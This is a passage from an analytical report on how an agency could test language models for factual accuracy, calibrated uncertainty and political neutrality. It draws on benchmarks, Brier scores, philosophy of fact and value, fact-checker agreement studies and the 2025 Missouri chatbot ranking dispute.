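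Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which omits questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67 and 79% of answers correct. Those figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate. It is a very small model that presumably can answer few of the questions correctly but usually declines to answer the others.

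In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs Haas and colleagues' questions itself, took the opposite approach by adding an instruction not to abstain, and it withdrew its older scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that models given the question alone had differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time. Both approaches make sense, because Epoch wants to know what a model knows and Artificial Analysis also wants to know whether it recognises what it doesn't know. But two respected testers now give models opposite instructions, so a contract that required a minimum "factual accuracy score" would have to say which instruction applied.

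An agency would also have to specify whether the model may search the web. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on their questions when models can use search tools. The FACTS suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), averages four tests, and its best score at launch was 68.8%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). A model's scores can differ widely between these tests. According to the breakdown in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a separate set it could answer with search. The agency would do best to test the model with the tools its staff will have.

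Truthfulness is easier to measure in short answers than in briefings, which an agency is more likely to request. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three model families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of individual claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. They confirmed 68.4% of the claims and clearly refuted about 1%. For the other 30.5%, the evidence was inconclusive. From the same data, a vendor could report a 1% error rate and a critic could reply that nearly a third of the claims had no support. A rule for judging long answers therefore has to specify how to count claims that nobody can check.

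Finally, a model that gives the right answer once may not give it again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a group. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. Most of the mistakes (73%) involved seeing things in pictures, so the drop would probably be smaller for written questions alone. Still, an agency that asks each question once will overestimate how dependable a model is, and a vendor's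 model could pass a test and then fail when the test is repeated.

### Putting a number on uncertainty

The order's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty sounds vaguer than a demand for correct facts, but testers can make it surprisingly exact.

Looking for cautious phrases is not enough to tell whether a model knows the answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests had no hedge.

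It works better to have the model attach a probability to each claim. If the tester knows whether the claim is true, they can then calculate a Brier score, a measure that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower penalty is better. A model that gives 0.7 to a true claim gets a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A model that gives 0.99 to a false claim gets (0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.98, nearly eleven times as much. A model that answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 on every claim. The tester averages the penalties over many claims.

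The useful feature of this score is that a model cannot improve its expected result by bluffing. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 70% likely. A model that states 0.7 will pay 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 0.99 instead, the expected penalty rises to about 0.29. More generally, if the real chance is q, the expected penalty is

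(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero when the stated probability equals the real chance and grows as the two move apart in either direction, so underconfidence adds as much to the penalty as an equal amount of overconfidence. The second part depends only on how uncertain the matter is. But under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the model does best by always guessing.

The Brier score measures more than calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the user tell which claims are true, and its Brier score is 0.25. A model that gives 0.9 to each true claim and 0.1 to each false one is less well calibrated, because it should have been more confident, but it is far more useful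 and has a better score of 0.01. A contract that required only calibration would accept the first model.

Good calibration overall can also hide a political lean. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 200 claims, 100 that conservatives would welcome and 100 that progressives would. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are true, then 140 of the 200 are true, which matches the model's 70%. Yet the model has underrated the claims that conservatives welcome and overrated the others. Testers could detect this by scoring the two groups separately. This would measure one kind of political bias without relying on a theory of neutrality, although someone would still have to sort the claims into groups.

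The main limit of the Brier score is that somebody must know the outcome, as with elections, published statistics and settled history. Testers can't use it to score a model's answer on whether a minimum-wage rise reduces employment, because no later event will settle that question. They can break the question into parts that have known answers, such as what most surveys of economists have found, but a model's score on the parts is only indirect evidence of how well it judges the whole.

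A model's stated probabilities may also not match the prose that users read. It might give 0.7 when a tester demands a number but write "clearly" when an official asks for a paragraph. And a probability cannot convey that a question is ambiguous. Evans and colleagues give the example of calling Everest the biggest mountain, which is true of its height but not its volume. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out something needed to answer them. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and in only 27 did they point out the gap or state what they had assumed. Political questions often have such gaps ("Did crime go up under the last president?" depends on which crimes and which years), and a model that fills one without saying so can give a confident, correct answer to a question the user did not ask.

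### Accurate in every sentence and still slanted

All these measures judge one claim at a time. The grading instructions for *SimpleQA Verified* state that "only the direct answer matters", so the grader ignores anything else that does not contradict the reference answer. A model could get full marks for giving the right unemployment figure even if it added one-sided commentary.

An answer can also be slanted when every sentence in it is correct and relevant. Suppose researchers have established ten findings about the minimum wage, all true and equally important. Five are favourable to a rise and five are unfavourable. A model that has room for four of them can choose in 210 ways:

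| Findings reported | Calculation | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| Two from each side | 10 × 10 | 100 |
| Three from one side, one from the other | 2 × 10 × 5 | 100 |
| All four from one side | 2 × 5 | 10 |

(There are 10 ways to choose two findings out of five, 10 ways to choose three and 5 ways to choose one or four. The doubling is there because either side can be the favoured one.)

All 210 reports would score 100% for factual accuracy, and a model that was properly confident of each finding would have an excellent Brier score. But someone who read one of the ten one-sided reports could easily conclude that all the evidence supports the same side.

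A single lopsided answer proves little, because a model that picked its four findings at random in the same example would favour one side in 110 of 210 cases. A repeated slant towards the same side is better evidence. A random pick would favour, say, the supporters of a rise in 55 of 210 cases, or about 26%, so five independent answers in a row would do so roughly once in 800 times. Slant by omission is therefore measurable in principle, provided that the tester has many answers and an agreed list of what each could have included. The example assumed such a list and treated all ten findings as equally important, but in practice people argue over both.

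Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also rules out using true statements to mislead. They would enforce the narrow kind. They also want AI systems to be broadly truthful, but consider that too vague for precise standards. As a partial remedy, they suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. A system that had left out half the evidence would then have to admit it or state a falsehood, which would violate the narrow standard. This could help an official who is chatting with a model and already has doubts, but not people who later read a briefing the model wrote and can't question it.

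Wording can also slant an answer. If a rise would eliminate 20,000 of four million jobs, a model can write that it "would destroy 20,000 jobs" or that "99.5% of jobs would survive". Both are accurate, but they leave quite different impressions. Labels have the same effect. Supporters of the American tax on inherited wealth call it the "estate tax", and opponents often call it the "death tax". A fact-checker would find the same rate under either name. A tester can easily count such terms, but deciding which one is neutral requires a different type of judgement from checking the rate.

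Requiring equal space for both sides is the obvious remedy for one-sided selection, but it produces errors of its own. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff documented the best-known case in *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although climate scientists were by then nowhere near evenly divided. Reporters had followed a professional rule about hearing both sides and left readers with a false picture of the science. Weber warned against this error of treating the middle position as the objective one.

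Suppose instead that eight of the ten findings favour one side and two favour the other. A report with two from each side would include all of the weaker side's findings but only a quarter of the stronger side's, making the evidence look evenly divided. A report with three from the stronger side and one from the weaker would be much closer to the evidence, although it would have been slanted when the findings divided five to five. No fixed ratio can be right in both cases, so a tester who wants to mark an answer for balance has to decide first how the evidence divides, and on many political questions the two sides disagree about that.

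## Where does factual accuracy end and contested value begin?

Before deciding how the evidence on a political question divides, a tester has to know which parts of an answer are matters of evidence. Some sentences don't fit the usual division between facts, which a grader can mark right or wrong, and values, which a grader should leave alone. If every sentence did, a contract could demand accuracy about facts and restraint about values, and there would be much less to argue over.

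### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The distinction between facts and values owes a lot to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality described how things are and then, without explaining the change, began telling readers how things ought to be. Facts alone do not imply an "ought", and Weber's separation of findings from judgements relies on this point. For example, an estimate of how many jobs a minimum-wage rise would eliminate does not settle whether the rise is worth it.

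A grader can follow Weber by checking the job estimate and leaving the verdict open. If the estimate is false, though, a case against the rise that relies on it loses a premise.

But Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises. It does not imply that every sentence is purely factual or purely evaluative, and most of the philosophical difficulty comes from sentences that seem to be both.

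### Words that describe and judge at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" thick concepts. Facts limit their use, because nobody can correctly accuse a man of treachery if he betrayed no one. But people who use these words are normally also praising or condemning something.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made "cruel" his main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A parent who calls a child's teacher cruel is both describing and criticising the teacher. A historian can also write that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation. A grader who had to label "The king was cruel" as either fact or value would have no good choice.

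The standard reply, associated with the British philosopher R. M. Hare, is to separate the description in "cruel", something like "causes deep suffering", from the disapproval. A grader could then check the description and ignore the disapproval. Putnam answered that nobody can state the description without relying on the evaluation. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person astray to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

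Putnam seems to be right about the meaning of the word, but a grader doesn't need a full definition. Williams thought that an outsider could learn to follow a community's use of a thick concept without sharing its values, as an atheist can learn what believers count as blasphemy. In the same way, a grader can fail an answer that calls a ruler cruel without citing any act that supports the word. Banning such words altogether would be a mistake. A history of a massacre that used only the word "died" for the villagers would contain no value judgement, but it would be less informative and arguably more slanted than one that used "murdered". Putnam also objected only to the belief that every statement is either factual or evaluative, and never denied that facts and values can be distinguished in many cases.

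### Concepts whose correct use is in dispute

People mostly agree on the clear cases of "cruel". In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed words for which even that agreement can be missing, including "art", "democracy" and "social justice". Calling something a democracy credits it with an achievement that people value. That achievement has several parts, people rank them differently, and new circumstances can change what counts. Each side knows that others reject its usage and defends its own against theirs.

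Two people could agree on every event in a country's recent history and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. If the country holds honest elections but lets the winning party close opposition newspapers, someone who thinks democracy is mainly about majority rule may call it a flawed democracy, while someone who puts liberties first may say it is not a democracy.

Gallie tried to answer the objection that these two people mean different things by one word. He required that the rival users trace the concept back to a shared example, and that their competition plausibly helps to develop it, so that they are arguing about one thing. If a grader replaced the word with two terms and checked each, the two people would still disagree about which version deserves the name.

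That is a fair answer in philosophy, but the reply works quite well for grading. A grader can check both "The country held competitive elections last year" and "It meets this index's published definition of a democracy." The grader can't fail a model for choosing one reasonable definition over another unless the contract named the definition beforehand. "Bias" and "fairness" may well be contested in Gallie's way too, in which case the contract's own terms would be in dispute.

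### How the cost of error enters

The objections so far concern vocabulary, and careful wording can deal with much of the problem. The next objection applies even to sentences without loaded words, such as "This rise would eliminate few jobs."

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers tried to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated how researchers come up with an idea from how they justify it, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence. Richard Rudner disputed this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't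 contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A little algebra makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

p > A / (A + R).

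Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a wage rise would eliminate few jobs. Someone who thinks false reassurance is four times as bad as a false alarm needs a probability above 80% to claim that few jobs would be lost, so they will not make the claim. Someone who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as false reassurance needs only 20% and will make it. They read the evidence the same way, and a grader who compared their conclusions with the evidence would find no factual error in either.

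Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, replied in 1956 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. He thought scientists should report probabilities and let the people who act on them judge how bad each possible mistake would be. The same evidence about a batch of vaccine might justify giving it to animals but not to children, so no single threshold for accepting the finding could be right for every decision. This approach suits language models well, because a model can output a probability such as 70%, and testers can score these probabilities whenever the outcomes become known.

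Rudner had anticipated this response. He argued that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 70% confident of something is different from accepting a second claim about one's confidence. That answer seems adequate, but it does not address a problem Douglas raised in a 2000 paper.

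Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists examined slides of rat livers from a 1978 study and had to decide whether doubtful growths were tumours. Later reviewers of the same slides reached different counts. Counting the doubtful growths as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous and favours stricter regulation, while leaving them out does the reverse. This choice comes before anyone calculates a probability, so it still affects the probability reported by a scientist who follows Jeffrey's advice. Reporting the result under both counts would help, but no report can do this for every small decision behind a result.

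In later work, Douglas allowed values to influence how much evidence a person requires, but not to serve as evidence. Her detached sense of objectivity rules out that second use. A model that requires very strong evidence before it calls a drug safe stays within this limit.

How much this objection matters depends on p. For the date of a treaty, p is so close to 1 that every reasonable threshold gives the same result, so the objection is harmless. It is most serious where the evidence is informative but too weak to settle the question, as it is in a lot of political argument.

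### Which questions are still open?

A grader also has to decide which questions deserve more than one answer. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a book about coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin studied how journalists made that decision. He described three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists feel free to endorse values that they assume everyone shares. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides and keep their own views out. They ignore those in the sphere of deviance or treat them as unfit to be heard.

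The boundaries can move without any new evidence. Opposition to the war became more respectable in the news as politicians in Washington divided over it. A model that learns from large amounts of journalism presumably picks up some of these boundaries, and people whose opinions fall outside them will see its balanced answers as one-sided.

A grader can largely avoid Hallin's problem by asking how strong the evidence for a claim is and ignoring the standing of those who doubt it. Records show that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, which settles the question however many people doubt it. A question can also remain open on the evidence after respectable people have stopped discussing it.

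But that works only for facts. Hardly anyone wants a model to give slavery's defenders equal time, yet no measurement shows that slavery is wrong. The question is closed because almost everyone agrees, and a grader who treats it as closed should acknowledge relying on that agreement. Relying on agreement causes little trouble with slavery but much more with a question like whether eating meat is wrong, where someone has to decide how much agreement is enough.

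### How well do ordinary people draw the line?

Philosophers have difficulty drawing a sharp line between fact and value, and surveys suggest that most people do not find the distinction easy to use either. In early 2018, Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* asked 5,035 American adults to classify each of 12 statements as factual, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove it, or as opinion. Pew counted five as factual, five as opinion and two as borderline.

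Most people correctly classified at least three of the five statements in each set, but somebody guessing at random would do that well on a set half the time. Answers also differed by party. Among Democrats, 89% recognised Obama's birthplace as a factual matter, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to mistake the claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" for a factual statement (37%, compared with 17% of Republicans).

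Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a March 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans that reused Pew's ten clear items and added two. The average score was 59.9%, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. The table gives the share of respondents who correctly classified each of several statements.

| Statement | Classification | Pew, 2018 | Mettler and Mondak, 2019 |
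|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in the United States | Fact | 77% | 70% |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | Fact | 68% | 73% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Fact (a false one) | Not asked | 26% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy | Opinion | 73% | 69% |
| Illegal immigrants are a very big problem for the country | Opinion | 68% | 59% |
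| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | Not asked | 48% |

Many people seem to take "factual statement" to mean "true statement" and so classify false claims as opinions, which probably explains the result for the age of the Earth. Pew similarly found that people who wrongly classified a factual statement as opinion usually disagreed with it. Explaining the definition of a factual statement to graders and letting them practise should therefore remove some of the errors.

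Partisan errors look more stubborn. Mettler and Mondak found that education, cognitive ability and political knowledge went with fewer careless mistakes but hardly any reduction in mistakes that favoured the respondent's own party. Those became more common as people's feelings about the two parties moved further apart. An agency could hire well-informed graders and still get partisan verdicts. (Later work by Graham and Yair suggests that some of the partisan gap comes from respondents cheering for their side in a survey, but that removing it leaves them no better at the task.)

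Europeans, like Americans, have trouble telling facts from opinions. Goldberg and Marquart asked people in ten European countries to classify six statements about the European Union, and report in *That's just, like, your opinion* (2024) that respondents had "considerable difficulties" with both facts and opinions.

Thomas Firey, a critic, objected that what counts as "a significant portion" of ISIS's territory is a matter of judgement, and Mettler and Mondak now think the item belongs with the borderline ones. They kept it as a fact because the group had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017, and hardly anyone could call that insignificant. A vague word is less of a problem when the figure behind it is extreme. Pew's own borderline item, that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", is harder to classify. A grader could look up the number of fraudulent votes, but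 would still need to know how many it takes to undermine a result.

### How far do fact-checkers agree?

Professional fact-checkers are a better guide to what trained graders could do. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), a close study of how they work, argues that they have practical ways of reaching a judgement. It responds to some critics who think political debate is too full of values for fact-checking to be possible. Two well-known studies seem to contradict each other, however, about whether different fact-checkers reach the same judgement.

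Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared the Washington Post's Fact Checker with PolitiFact, a site that rates politicians' claims on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Both had rated only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range, particularly when politicians had chosen ambiguous words. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim put agreement at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect, and judged this well below what social scientists accept.

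Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match claims that PolitiFact and the rumour-checking site Snopes had both examined between 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 matches and only one real contradiction.

The raw numbers are closer than those conclusions. Lim's two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared statements, or 64%. Lee and colleagues' pair gave the same rating to 521 of 749, or 70%. The studies differ mainly in how they treat the rest. Lim counted differences in rating as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues read through their 228 mismatches and explained nearly all of them away:

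| Reason for the mismatch | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Satire" | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One checked earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The material also differed. Lim studied statements by politicians, who have reasons to be ambiguous, whereas Snopes often checks rumours that are simply false.

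Lee and colleagues probably should have treated the 59 differences of focus as real differences of judgement. In one, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", because their salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", because their office budgets had gone up. Both had the facts right but differed over how much the budgets should count in the claim's favour. Excluding the 57 pairs that were not really about the same claim leaves 692. The 59 differences of focus and the single contradiction make up about 9% of those. That share is small, but it would matter to a vendor whose contract depended on the rating.

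Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, that the Washington Post and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether Donald Trump's statements as president were false, but their ratings of how deceptive the statements were had a correlation of only 0.45. The Post's database listed only false or misleading claims, which made disagreement about falsity harder to detect. When Trump claimed to have won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave the claim its worst ordinary rating, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

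Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and PolitiFact leaves out opinions. High agreement among them therefore applies to claims that at least one organisation had already judged checkable. It is weak evidence of how often they would agree about a random page of a model's writing.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging result for an agency worried about partisan graders. In the study, 1,128 ordinary Americans rated 207 news articles from only the headline and opening, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article before rating it. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers from each political side matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

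### Six prompts, sorted

The table applies all this to six requests that a government user might send to a model, beginning with the most factual.

| Prompt | What a grader can mark | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did President Johnson sign the Civil Rights Act? | The date, July 2, 1964 | Nothing |
| What was the US poverty rate in 2021? | Whether the figure matches a named measure | Which measure best captures poverty |
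| Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment? | Whether the answer reports the main findings correctly, with the confidence they support | How strong the evidence must be for a plain yes or no |
| Why do politicians keep giving handouts to the rich? | Who gained from which tax laws, and how much | Whether a tax cut is a "handout" |
| Rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. | The events cited, and whether the order follows from the stated criteria | Which criteria count, and how much |
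| Is the death penalty wrong? | Claims about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions | The verdict |

A question about the US poverty rate can have two accurate answers, even though it looks as simple as a question about a date. The Census Bureau publishes an official rate, which was 11.6% in 2021, and a supplemental rate, which was 7.8%. The supplemental measure counts tax credits and pandemic relief payments, so anyone who wants to show that the relief worked would naturally choose it. A model is accurate if it gives either figure and names the measure. If it gives only the number, readers have to guess which measure it used.

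The user's question about handouts contains a judgement. A model accepts that judgement if it simply explains why politicians give handouts, but lecturing the user about loaded language doesn't answer the question. A grader can check whether the model separates the tax figures from the label "handouts", and whether it treats the wording the same way when another user asks why politicians keep punishing success.

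### The Missouri ranking

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, complained about this ranking in 2025. On June 23, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that looks for bias in technology, had asked six chatbots for it. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused. Two weeks later Bailey used the state's consumer protection law to demand explanations and internal documents from four of the companies. *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, calls the request for a ranking a "straightforward historical question".

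Bailey's evidence was that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, supported Israel in other ways and has Jewish relatives. When JTA put the question to ChatGPT for *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Even if a grader found every item on both lists accurate, that would not produce a ranking. MRC Free Speech America added another criterion, pointing out that recorded antisemitic incidents rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, mostly under Joe Biden.

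The weights can easily decide the order. Suppose that President A scores 9 out of 10 for policy towards Israel and 3 for personal conduct, and President B scores 6 and 7. If policy counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.2 to 6.3. If it counts for 30%, B wins by 6.7 to 4.8. The order changes when policy counts for four sevenths, or about 57%, and historical records can't settle whether it should count for more or less than that. Someone who thinks policy towards Israel is no measure of antisemitism would give it no weight at all. A ranking would be beyond reasonable dispute only if one president did better on every criterion anyone could sensibly propose.

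Parts of these answers still deserved to fail. Meta AI put Biden first even though it said its search results contained "no direct information" about his stance. Some chatbots held Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" of a 2017 rally in Charlottesville against him. A grader could check whether they mentioned, as Grok did, that he also condemned the neo-Nazis there. The attorney general's claims can be checked in the same way. Bailey (2025) told Microsoft that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had put Trump last, but the test his letter cites recorded that Copilot refused to answer.

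In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek called it "performatively ridiculous" to treat such a list as fraud. One can agree with her and still think that a buyer may reject a model because its list contains unsupported claims.

### Grading the mixed cases

The date of the Civil Rights Act is a matter of fact under every theory discussed here, while facts alone cannot settle whether the death penalty is wrong. The objections don't undermine these clear cases, but they do show that many politically important questions lie between them, and that fact and value are usually mixed within a single answer or even a single word.

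A grader can handle many of these by marking individual claims instead of whole answers. For the Missouri rankings, the grader would separately mark whether the events were accurate and whether the chatbot stated its criteria and followed them, but would not mark where Trump ranked. This requires a third verdict besides right and wrong, for claims that depend on a disputed definition or weighting. Graders from different political sides could classify a sample separately, and any claim they kept disagreeing on would get the third verdict.

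Graders should not put every difficult claim in the third group. If they set aside every disputed claim, their verdicts will be very reliable, but they will mostly be testing dates and statistics, and a model could be badly slanted in everything they left out. They should publish the share of claims they set aside, so that readers can tell whether the accuracy score covers 95% of the model's claims or only 40%.

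Merging the marks into one figure causes a similar loss. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. So more than half of all the answers failed only on someone's judgement of their bias or sources, and a vendor who saw only the 90% figure would not know whether to correct the facts or dispute the judgement.

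## Can political neutrality be defined without taking a side?

Suppose a grader has checked every factual claim in a language model's answer about school vouchers, which are public funds that parents can spend on private schooling. The grader still has to judge how the answer handles whether vouchers are a good idea. No fact settles that question, but Executive Order 14319 requires the model to be neutral about it. Political neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others, but any definition of "favouring" seems to depend on a viewpoint too.

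People can often tell which of two answers is more one-sided without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would look like, just as they could tell which of two rooms was warmer before anyone agreed where to put zero on a thermometer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that political bias cannot be well defined because political neutrality is not. But a contract under which a model can fail for bias does need at least a rough idea of what counts as neutral.

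### Aim, procedure and effect

Political philosophers have mostly asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, such as religious and secular ones. Gaus writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of them seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is "considerable confusion" about what it is.

The American philosopher John Rawls separated three meanings in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Applied to a company that develops a language model, they are roughly these:

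- Neutrality of aim: the developer does nothing in order to promote one view over another. It is not trying to make users favour vouchers or oppose them.
- Neutrality of procedure: the developer follows rules that do not depend on which view is better, such as treating like cases alike and giving each side an equal chance to make its case.
- Neutrality of effect: the model's answers do not make users more likely to accept one view than another.

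Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any set of laws will help some ways of life spread while others fade. Will Kymlicka also thought that a state could be neutral in how it justifies its laws even if some ways of life did better under them. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), he argued that critics who thought a supposedly neutral state was biased towards individualistic lives had misread the theory.

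Neutral aims are not enough to make a policy neutral, however. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion the official one. They have no opinion on whether it is true and only expect it to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim is neutral between religions, but most people would say that the policy is not. The political lean that language models absorb from web writing may likewise be unintended, and a rule that forbids only intentional bias would then miss it.

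Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which concerns the policy itself rather than the intentions behind it or its results. A state is neutral in this sense if it gives rival views equivalent help or hindrance. Paired prompts are a natural way to test a language model for this, because they show whether it helps a supporter of vouchers as readily as an opponent. Tahzib (2019) argues that neutrality has several dimensions: consequences, justifications and intentions. If so, a model could be neutral on only some of them.

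### The problem of the baseline

Patten defines neutrality of effect as having no unequal effects "relative to an appropriate baseline", and people can also disagree about which baseline is appropriate. Suppose 60 of 100 users favour vouchers before they read a model's answer and 55 favour them afterwards. If the baseline is what the users thought before, the answer is biased against vouchers. If the baseline is what they would think after a day of careful research, and only 50 would then favour vouchers, the answer is biased towards them. If the baseline is public opinion, and 55% of the whole country favours vouchers, the answer is neutral.

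The first baseline amounts to not changing anyone's mind. A model could meet it only by leaving out the facts most likely to change minds, so it is less safe than it may look.

Doing nothing does not avoid the problem. The philosopher Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality, discussed cases like this one. A country has long sold food to one of two neighbours, and the two go to war. If the country keeps selling, it helps its customer fight, but if it stops, it harms a customer that was relying on it. Which choice is neutral depends on whether one compares it with normal trade or with no trade. A model that declines to discuss vouchers is in a similar position, since its silence leaves unchallenged whatever users have already heard.

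### Fisher and colleagues' eight approximations

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) uses similar considerations to argue that no model can be fully neutral, though some of its arguments are stronger than others.

They rightly point out that neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, but Patten has a good reply. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that people can adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also staying out. Its reason would not be impartial, but it would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a buyer that wants neutral models because it values tolerance has not taken a side on vouchers.

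Fisher and colleagues also argue that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are political too. This is a good objection to a model that always recommends a compromise, but it does not apply to one that describes both sides and recommends nothing. They add that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, which is an objection specifically to neutrality of effect.

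Their point about evidence is harder to answer. Nobody can be sure what effects an answer will have or fully see a developer's intentions, so a tester cannot confirm that either is neutral. Models also pick up leanings from training data and human ratings. Even a model that was neutral on average could lean in a particular answer, so a contract would have to set a tolerance and require testing many answers.

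Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to the full range of systems on offer.

| Level | Approximation | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's requests is itself biased |
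| Answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering directly | Users may be confused, and stating the current budget can look like endorsing it |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The answer can influence people despite the label |
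| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | The model cannot adapt to a user's circumstances |
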